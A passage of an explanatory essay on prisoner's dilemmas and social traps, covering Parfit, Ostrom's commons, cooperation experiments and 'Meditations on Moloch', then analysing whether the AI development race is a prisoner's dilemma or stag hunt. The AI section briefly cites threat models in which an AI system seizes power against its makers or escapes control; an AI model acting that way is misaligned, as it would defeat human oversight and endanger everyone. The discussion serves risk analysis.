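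Gauthier's players are also in a different game, because a player who visibly binds herself before choosing has made an additional move. Team reasoners are too, because a player who ranks outcomes by how well the pair does has different payoffs from Tanya's. This last criticism is the weakest, because changing the players' payoffs doesn't explain why they choose high in the game of high and low, where both already want the same outcome.

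Binmore's reply is convincing for a true prisoner's dilemma played once by people who choose independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he and Sugden also criticise using the game to study how rational people come to cooperate, because joint cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so the problem would have no solution. His reply leaves open the possibility that people in real dilemmas can often bind themselves or think as a team, but it means that anyone who relies on this has to show that they can.

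### Parfit's distinction

Suppose the first three steps are sound. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit denied that they refute the theory that each person should do what is best for himself. He distinguished between a theory being individually self-defeating, where a person who successfully follows it does worse by its own standard than he otherwise would have, and collectively self-defeating, where everyone does worse if all follow it than if none do.

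In a prisoner's dilemma, the theory of self-interest is only collectively self-defeating. Whatever Cinque does, Tanya does better by confessing than by staying silent. The third step compares a world where both prisoners follow the theory with one where neither does, but neither prisoner can choose between those worlds. A theory of what is rational for one person doesn't fail just because a group does badly by acting on it.

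Parfit thought that a theory of morality is different, because people are meant to share it. In one version of the shared bill, each of the six diners is a parent ordering for a child. If morality requires each parent to put her own child first, each should order the expensive dish, but if they all do, every child ends up worse off than if all six had ordered the cheap one. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality, which includes such duties, needs revision. A morality that gave all the parents the same aim, such as the good of all six children, couldn't fail in this way if everyone followed it successfully.

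Among Gauthier's players, those whom others recognise as straightforward maximisers miss out on cooperation, which might seem to make self-interest individually self-defeating too. Parfit answered that a self-interested person in that position should try to become trustworthy, and a theory can recommend changing one's motives without being false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case involving only one person, a patient attached to a device that passes an electric current through the body. Every day for ten years, the patient can turn the current up one setting and receive $1,000. No one can feel the difference between adjacent settings, so turning it up seems rational each time. After ten years the patient has about $3.65 million and is in such pain that any rational person would give it all back to return to the first setting. If we treat each day's decision as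 a separate player's, this is a many-player dilemma, but every gain and loss falls on the same person. The encyclopedia treats the puzzle as a separate problem about preferences, because the puzzle depends on differences too small to notice but large when added up.

### Does teaching the theory make people selfish?

The political theorist S. M. Amadae, who wrote *Prisoners of Reason*, makes a different criticism. She argues that this picture of rationality helps produce the behaviour it describes. According to *The World That Game Theory Built*, a Center for Humane Technology article based on a podcast interview with her, people who are taught that ruthless strategy is the only rational way to act come to expect it of others and feel that they must join in or lose.

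Her evidence in the interview is an anecdote from teaching in Finland, where people trust each other a good deal and where, she says, students who encounter the prisoner's dilemma "just cooperate". She cites no study that compares people before and after they learn game theory. Robert Frank and two colleagues reported in 1993 that American economics students defected more often in a prisoner's dilemma than other students. That fits her claim, but less cooperative people may also be more likely to choose economics.

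Amadae's account of game theory is partly wrong. She says it treats everything valuable as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, but both players in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by cooperating. A reader commenting on the article also objected that game theory explains what players do and doesn't prescribe selfishness.

Her charge is most plausible where cooperation depends on trust. In an example that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty former classmates sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, each gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If each of the other nineteen is 90% likely to hold back, holding back is worth about $135 on average. At 85%, it is worth only about $46. A course that made students slightly more suspicious of each other could therefore change their best choice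 without making them greedier. Suspicion would not change the best choice in a true prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is best there whatever the others do.

### Firms and states

The self-defeat argument assumes that each party is a single chooser with one ranking of outcomes. That is a bigger assumption for a company or a government than for a prisoner. Gregory Kavka showed that even one person's choice can look like a dilemma between parts of the self. In his example, one side of a hungry person wants a healthy granola bar, the other wants chocolate gelato, and both would accept orange sherbet. If each side insists on its favourite, the person buys nothing, which both rank below the sherbet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this model may suit corporations and governments, whose internal disputes are often public. A firm's apparently rational choice may be a result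 that none of its departments wanted.

Sen's objections also apply to organisations. A company's directors may care about more than profit, and a government may keep a promise that has become inconvenient. Neither has to resemble its rivals to do so. But the paperclip example suggests that such concern may not be enough, because rival states may care very little about each other's losses.

Superrationality requires much more. Rival firms have different leaders, resources and prospects, so one firm's decision is weak evidence about another's. If a firm that defects alone takes most of the market and one that cooperates alone goes bankrupt, T − S is so large that the firms would have to be almost certain of making the same choice. Even then, a causal decision theorist would tell them to defect.

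Gauthier's argument depends on transparency, and organisations may be more transparent than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that firms and countries may have to deliberate in public before they act. Firms and countries can also keep plans secret and replace their leaders, so a rival may read a government's current intentions correctly and still be wrong about what it will do next year. Team reasoning doesn't require the parties to be alike or completely transparent, but they have to think of themselves as a group, which is easier for allies than for enemies.

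Parfit's distinction applies to any party, whatever it knows about the others. A state that builds weapons purely out of self-interest isn't irrational just because all states would be safer if none built them. But if its leaders defend the decision by saying every government has a moral duty to put its own citizens first, they are in the same position as the six parents. When all governments act on that duty, the citizens of each are less safe than if none had.

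## How such traps are escaped, and what experiments show

If each player in a true prisoner's dilemma has good reason to defect, they can escape only by changing the game, not by reasoning better. They can play it repeatedly, alter the payoffs, remove options, check on each other or choose whom they play with.

### Playing again

Suppose Tanya and Cinque play round after round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight Tanya gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It is below 1 if she is impatient or if the game might end before then. If she is perfectly patient but thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9.

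If both keep cooperating, Tanya gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, δ has to be at least one half for cooperating to be worth as much as defecting. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 to Tanya and defecting is worth 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

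The threat of permanent defection is believable because neither player gains by cooperating once each expects the other to defect forever. But this also means that two players who defect from the start have no reason to stop. Bruns (2018) notes in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on governing shared resources, that repetition therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The table shows what each of Tanya's two strategies is worth over the whole game when δ is 0.8.

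| Tanya | Cinque cooperates until betrayed | Cinque always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until betrayed | R = 15 | S = 4 |
| Always defects | T = 9 | P = 5 |

Under the stag hunt formula, Tanya should start by cooperating if she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that Cinque will too. If δ is 0.6, the chance must be more than one half. Suspicious players may therefore defect even when the future matters enough to sustain cooperation.

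Permanent retaliation also means that a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If the players instead retaliate for two rounds and then cooperate again, δ has to be at least 0.62. One round of retaliation is never enough with these payoffs, because a defector gains 2 now and loses only 2 later.

Repetition doesn't sustain cooperation if the players know which round is last. In round 100 of 100, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. They can foresee this, so they know nothing they do in round 99 will change round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the first round on.

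One decisive prize has a similar effect. If two firms compete for a patent that will shut the loser out of the market, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate, however much the winner cares about the future. A large prize makes cooperation harder to sustain even when later rounds follow. If T were 50 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.96.

Retaliation is also hard to target in a group. In the four-player public-goods game, the formula again gives one half. But the only way to retaliate against a free-rider is to stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors just as much.

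### A hundred rounds at RAND

The players in Flood and Dresher's 1950 experiment, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, knew that there would be 100 rounds, so by the argument from the last round, they should always have defected. They could not talk to each other. The stakes were tiny and unequal. Joint cooperation earned Williams a cent and Alchian half a cent, while joint defection earned Williams half a cent and Alchian nothing.

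Over 100 rounds, Williams cooperated 78 times and Alchian 68 times. Both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. John Nash objected that the two men were playing one long game in which they could respond to each other, rather than 100 separate games. This explains why they cooperated, though reasoning strictly back from a known last round still leads to defection. A player who doubts that the other will reason this way can do well by cooperating for most of the game.

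One pair of colleagues playing for pennies can't show how people behave in general, but later experiments also found a good deal of cooperation. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments on social dilemmas found that people cooperated nearly half the time. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-shot games and about 40 in repeated ones.

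Unenforceable promises shouldn't matter in a true prisoner's dilemma, so these results suggest that many participants cared about more than the money. Someone who hates breaking promises may prefer R to T after making one, which gives her the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. It is less clear whether the effect would persist with much larger stakes, or with negotiators who answer to somebody else.

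### Fines and rewards

Fines change the payoffs directly, but a fine that is too small or falls on the wrong people may only replace one dilemma with another. The table adds fines to the usual prisoner's dilemma.

| Fine | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 for every defector | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 2.5 for anyone who defects alone | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
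| 2.5 for every defector | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | Cooperation is dominant |

The rule in the third row depends on a victim's complaint. If both players defect, neither is in a position to complain, so each still has to trust the other to cooperate. Bruns calls the game in the last row Concord, because people who think only of their own payoffs reach the best result.

Rewards work too, and the players can pay them to each other. Suppose Tanya and Cinque each promise to pay the other 2.2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A lone defector keeps only 2.8 of the 5, and a lone cooperator gets 2.2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now dominant. But somebody has to enforce the promises, because a player who has already benefited from the other's cooperation would rather not pay.

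### People who pay to punish

A person who punishes someone usually has to give something up, while everyone benefits if the offender behaves better afterwards. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, so a selfish person would leave it to others.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this with 240 students in an experiment published in 2002. Groups of four played the public-goods game with the numbers from the earlier example. Each student played six rounds with punishment and six without, and never met the same person twice in either half. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could spend a token to take three away from someone. Free-riding saves a player 12 tokens, so four such punishments would wipe out the gain.

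Since the players would never meet again, none could profit from improving another's behaviour. Even so, about 84% punished someone at least once. Three-quarters of the players contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the last round without punishment, whereas more than three-quarters contributed 15 or more in the last round with it.

Higher contributions didn't always leave groups richer, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. Gächter and two other colleagues later found that punishment left groups richer over 50 rounds but not over 10, when the tokens lost in establishing cooperation still outweighed the gains. In a similar game run in 16 cities, players in Athens and Muscat often punished not only free-riders but also people who had contributed more than they had, and cooperation there improved much less.

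### Contracts, inspectors and partners

Binding agreements work by removing options. If a contract made it impossible to defect alone, Tanya and Cinque would have no reason to defect. But it is hard to find someone to enforce such a contract, which is why the states in Fearon's model can't always make peace even when they know each other's strength.

An agreement also has to include everyone who could defeat its purpose by defecting. Three members of the four-player public-goods group can profit from a contract that leaves out the fourth. But if a single fishing fleet can empty a lake, the other fleets gain little by limiting only their own catch. Similarly, if any one AI developer could cause the harm on its own, an agreement to slow down would have to include every developer.

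Inspection doesn't change the payoffs, so without penalties it achieves nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, it shortens the time a defector can profit. If Cinque discovers a defection only after k rounds, Tanya collects T in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, detection after three rounds instead of one raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.79. The fine needed to deter defection also depends on detection. If an inspector catches one defector in five, the fine must exceed 10 to outweigh a gain of 2.

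Cooperators can also do well by seeking each other out. A cooperator averages 3m if a fraction m of her partners cooperate, and a defector averages 1 + 4n if a fraction n of his do. When people meet at random, m and n are equal and the defector always does better. But if 90% of a cooperator's partners cooperate and only 20% of a defector's do, she averages 2.7 and he averages 1.8.

Avoiding defectors does not protect people from damage that reaches everyone. People who refuse to trade with a polluting factory still breathe its smoke. Polluting in retaliation adds more smoke, and after a large enough disaster there may be no later round in which to retaliate and no one left to fine. Penalties, payments and inspection can still work, but they have to prevent the dangerous act rather than respond to the harm afterwards.

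The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, does this. Its members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members help poorer ones pay to switch to substitutes. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* calls the treaty remarkably successful and contrasts it with climate negotiations, where governments still disagree about who should bear the costs. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could replace them fairly cheaply, while almost every economic activity uses energy.

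### Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed Hardin's problem themselves, often for centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how they did it.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of the money, so he had a reason to look for them. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them every September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and a fisher who found another boat in his place had reason to object, so checking for violations took almost no extra effort.

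Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation water under customary rules since the Middle Ages, and a water court settles their disputes. According to CORE Econ, the court's rulings have no legal force, yet farmers almost always obey them out of respect for the community. This may overstate how independent the custom is from the state, since Spanish law recognises the court.

Ostrom also examined failures. At Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also in Turkey, rival groups of fishers never agreed on rules and kept adding boats. By comparing such cases with the successes, she arrived at eight conditions that long-lived arrangements tended to share:

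- clear limits on what the resource includes and who may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and tie people's burdens to their benefits;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders;
- cheap, local ways to settle disputes;
- a government that accepts the users' right to organise;
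- for large resources, small organisations nested inside larger ones.

These cases refute the claim that a commons needs either a private owner or a government to run it. They are weaker evidence that a new community could succeed by copying the list, because most of the successful communities had already lasted for generations when Ostrom studied them. The resources that worry people most also don't meet the first condition. For example, nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere the way Törbel could keep strangers' cows off its pasture.

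### Measuring a trap directly

Most experiments create a dilemma with money and watch how people behave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report an attempt to find out whether people are already in one. Their experiment asked more than 1,000 American college students what four weeks of TikTok or Instagram were worth to them in three situations:

1. The student leaves the platform and everyone else stays.
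2. The student leaves while the researchers also pay other participants at the university to leave.
3. All the participants leave together, including the student.

The researchers told students that they would later draw a random amount and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. Exaggerating couldn't raise the offer and might lose it, so students did best by answering truthfully. The table gives the averages for people who used the platform.

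| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave while others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first row shows that staying is individually rational, because it compares using the platform with being the one person left out. A company could cite it as proof that its users benefit, but it doesn't show that. The third row compares the present situation with one the students could reach only together. A student who would have to be paid $55 to leave alone, and who would pay $24 for everyone to leave, meets both conditions for a paradoxical interaction, and nobody has to guess her preferences from her behaviour.

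The figures also suggest that the students are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which those who agreed to leave together would be tempted to sneak back. If we set the present situation at P = 0, the average TikTok user has S = −55 and R = 24. Staying while others leave is worth 39 more than leaving with them, so T = 63, which gives the prisoner's dilemma ranking T > R > P > S.

The value of T is uncertain, though, because some of the others would presumably refuse to leave in the second situation. A completely empty platform might be worth nothing, which would make the game a stag hunt. An earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), calls such traps coordination failures, which fits the stag hunt better.

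Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence, but closing it would have made many of the others worse off. The average user would still have paid for it to close, so those who wanted it closed could in principle have compensated the rest. All the users would then have gained, though the platforms' owners would not.

The draft gives reasons to take the answers seriously. When the researchers asked about map apps in the same way, students wanted to keep them, so the method doesn't make every product look like a trap. The researchers would have students leave the platform together only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

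Simpler questions gave less consistent results. When asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did, although TikTok looked like the worse trap based on the payments. Among the users who said yes, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The participants were all students, who may fear missing out more than older people do.

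### "Meditations on Moloch"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that such escapes can last. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) argues that whenever people compete, someone gets ahead by sacrificing something else that everyone values. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Eventually nobody has an advantage, and everyone has lost what they gave up. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island give up art to spend more time looking for food, because rats that keep making art leave fewer surviving young.

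Alexander names four things that slow this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will keep up. Punishment doesn't reassure him, because it can enforce terrible rules as well as good ones. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses to do so or to enforce the rule. The system lasts even though everyone hates it, because the first person to stop would risk being killed.

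José Luis Ricón, another blogger, replied that real people are not so isolated. A family in that country could admit over dinner that they all hated the system, stop enforcing it among themselves and carefully tell their friends. Ricón also thinks Alexander underestimates norms and institutions. Nuclear stockpiles have shrunk, some countries live happily without armies, and factories haven't all moved to wherever the pollution rules are weakest. In his view, Alexander's conclusions depend on people being completely selfish, and might not hold if people were only 95% selfish.

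Alexander's fish farm example is a good test of this. A thousand fish farms on a lake would each earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700, but if only one farmer disconnects his, he earns $999.

Altruism would keep a farmer's filter running only if he valued another farmer's dollar at about 30 cents or more. The filter costs him $299 more than it saves him and saves the other farmers $999 between them. If he values their dollars at 5 cents, that saving is worth only about $50 to him. Ricón's other solution is a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 farmers sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Each farmer then earns $700 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if one farmer refuses, the other 999 would do better to go ahead without him and earn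 $699 each than to give up. Every farmer who expects this has a reason to hold out. A law that binds all the farmers avoids this difficulty.

*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, a forum post, defends Alexander with a different model. Its players don't choose anything. Each is born a cooperator or a defector and meets others at random, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. If x is the share of cooperators and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators average 3x and defectors 1 + 4x. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

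dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1 − 4x) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

This is negative unless x is 0 or 1, so a single defector is enough to start a decline that ends with no cooperators and lowers the average payoff from 3 to 1. The model fits the rats better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it describes a process in which those who don't make the sacrifice disappear. The post adds that Ricón's examples of cooperation don't refute Alexander if they exist only because resources are temporarily plentiful. That defence is hard to test because it doesn't specify when those resources should run out.

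The model's result also depends on players meeting at random and remembering nothing. Suppose instead that a fraction a of each player's encounters are with their own type and the rest are random. Cooperators then do better whenever a is above (1 + x)/(3 + x). This threshold is one third when cooperators are rare and one half when nearly everyone cooperates. The post's author agrees in a comment that memory or living near one's own kind can prevent the decline.

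Alexander's essay already contains part of this answer. He imagines a community that shuts out everything destructive, and points out that outsiders' diseases, armies and technologies could still destroy it.

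## The argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

An AI developer who expects someone else to build a dangerous system anyway seems to gain little by holding back. Many people who fear that advanced AI could end in disaster still defend building it quickly, and this is usually their reason. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Each developer or state could slow down.
2. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do.
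3. All of them would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.
4. They all know this.
5. They can't bind one another to hold back.

If all five premises are true, everyone races, and they all end up with a result they like less than another. The second and third premises make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The other three rule out cases in which the racers have no choice, don't see the loss coming, or could sign a contract to prevent it.

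### Who makes the argument

Most versions of the argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. He thought any treaty would be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash, who posts about AI online, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence amounts to using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate. A philosophy teacher quotes both men and rejects their reasoning in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026).

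Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the same outlook in American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and the title of the government's 2025 AI plan includes the words "Winning the Race". But a government that wants to win the race may not want everyone to hold back instead. If it would rather race, the third premise is false and it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

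*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes a more cautious claim than its title suggests. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

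Accelerating against a rival who doesn't raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this is worth more than the added risk:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the better chance of winning is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would get if both kept to the baseline. If c is 40, a country that expects its rival to keep to the baseline does best by doing the same. The game is then a stag hunt, and restraint is the better choice for a country that is more than 60% sure its rival will also show restraint.

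The RAND model also assumes that a government controls how fast its country's firms develop AI. A government that couldn't slow its firms down would have no choice to make, so the first premise wouldn't hold for that government, though it might still hold for each firm.

### How the game depends on the risk

In the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations, because two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens if a second racer can increase the risk.

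Two developers compete for a prize of 100. They share it if both hold back or both race, and a lone racer takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each of them 100. Its probability is 0 if nobody races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. The average payoffs are therefore:

- T = 100 − 200p₁ for racing alone;
- R = 50 for joint restraint;
- P = 50 − 150p₂ for a joint race;
- S = −100p₁ for holding back alone.

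| p₁ | p₂ | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 40 | 50 | −10 | −30 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 80 | 50 | −40 | −10 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 | 50 | −40 | −30 | Restraint is dominant |

In every row, both developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but racing is the dominant strategy only in the first. Showing that everyone would be better off without the race is therefore not enough to show that racing is anyone's dominant strategy.

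Against a rival who holds back, racing is the better choice if p₁ is below 0.25. Against a rival who races, it is the better choice if p₂ is below 1/3 + 2p₁/3. The second comparison depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If only the first system to be finished can cause a catastrophe, p₁ and p₂ are equal, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 25% and a stag hunt when it is above. If each racer instead has an independent chance of causing one, the game is a stag hunt only when that chance is between 25% and 33%, and above 33% restraint is dominant. The game is chicken when a lone racer would be fairly safe but two would make each other reckless.

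### Is racing the best selfish move?

Developers' behaviour can't settle whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because people can race without being in a situation that rewards it, as Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city whose horse is full of soldiers gains nothing by being first, however fast its neighbours are pulling. Grace writes that the distinction between racing and having reason to race matters in practice, because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments work only if racing is in the racers' interest.

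*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains a simple model of those interests. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is less than it would get from joint restraint if

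q > W / (W + D).

Ash thought that restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. That is right if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The post's author notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said it isn't zero. He argues that an agreement not to build should be possible by their own estimates.

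That conclusion depends on how much each of them wants to win. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 25%, and a leader who puts the risk at 10% is still in a prisoner's dilemma. One reader of the post observed that rapid progress could allow someone now alive to live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An older person might therefore accept a risk that a twenty-year-old would find unacceptable.

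The author adds that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is true, but the fear still makes restraint harder. Suppose q is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, the side has to be more than 71% sure.

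### Two routes to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that fit the racing argument, then change them in three steps. They stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
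| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Their case for the first change rests on five separate dangers. An AI system may seize power against its makers' wishes, or people may use an obedient one to seize power themselves. A state that fears defeat may start a war to prevent it. Rapid change may break down one institution after another, or people may hand over control to AI a little at a time because their competitors do. Technical work on making AI obey its designers addresses only the first of these. The others require treaties, laws and changes of habit, which take time. Racing also reduces the value of the technical work. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. A test that finds a system dangerous is also of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping.

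These are good reasons to think a joint race is bad, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma if P drops from 2 to 1. The dangers would support the conclusion more strongly if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also counted them against the lone racer, who could lose control of an AI system or provoke a war.

For the second change, they question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model, train their own on its answers or sabotage the project. An AI system that helps to design its successors might open up a large lead quickly, but the faster this happens, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it. These doubts lower T to 3, the same as R. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still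 race.

The result therefore depends on raising R from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this partly by what rivals could gain from working together, for instance on safety techniques and preventing misuse. They also assume that states can make agreements that reduce the danger, which anyone who accepts the fifth premise will deny. The last row describes how the game could look with workable agreements, so it isn't evidence that states will reach them.

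Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept more of what the racers believe. They grant that the first state with a superintelligence could overpower all the others, and that states know this and care most about survival. They then argue that each of these beliefs makes racing more dangerous for the racer:

- A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system is finished. If it can steal the technology instead, the leader has no lead.
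- A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. It would bring such an advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

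The argument's strength is that the power of superintelligence makes it both worth racing for and dangerous. A sceptic who thinks it would be less powerful can dismiss some of the dangers, but then has less reason to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

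Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

Another of their examples is much less comforting. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% risk, so it builds. This is also a stag hunt, since America would hold back if it were certain that China wouldn't build one, but it would have to be more than 90% sure. Including the risk of war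 among the dangers of building would lower that threshold. If building carried a 40% risk of disaster, America would need to be only a little more than 60% sure. Even so, a state that dreads foreign domination as much as extinction needs a great deal of trust in its rival to hold back.

### If the rival is going to race anyway

Defenders of racing can concede all this and still argue that restraint is pointless if the rival has already decided to race, because most of the danger would exist anyway and racing would at least reduce the chance of being dominated. This reasoning is correct in a stag hunt.

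Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, so they take no position on what to do about one that is. A state that races shows others that it might soon dominate them, which may persuade them to race too. If the state holds back, it can still use diplomacy or threats to keep them from starting.

Unlike the two prisoners, states choose over several years and watch each other, so one state's restraint may affect what another does. But with the payoffs of 80, 50, 20 and −10 from the first row of the four-case table, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than 50 percentage points. For example, if the rival would race with 90% probability in response to racing and 60% in response to restraint, racing is still better.

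Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied in 2025 that an AGI race was under way. They noted that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and developers published many strong models for anyone to download. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which introduces a set of papers commissioned with RAND, treats the race as already real and likely to intensify. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if getting to AGI first is the main purpose of its AI policy. On either definition, a race is easier to influence when it has only begun than after each side has committed itself.

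### Can they bind or check one another?

Players in a stag hunt will cooperate if they are assured that the others will, but in a prisoner's dilemma they will cooperate only if penalties or something else changes the payoffs. This explains why critics of the racing argument disagree about treaties. Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement not to build superintelligence would hardly need enforcement, since states would not want to build it if they trusted each other not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong enforcement, perhaps with severe economic sanctions, in case racing is more attractive than they believe.

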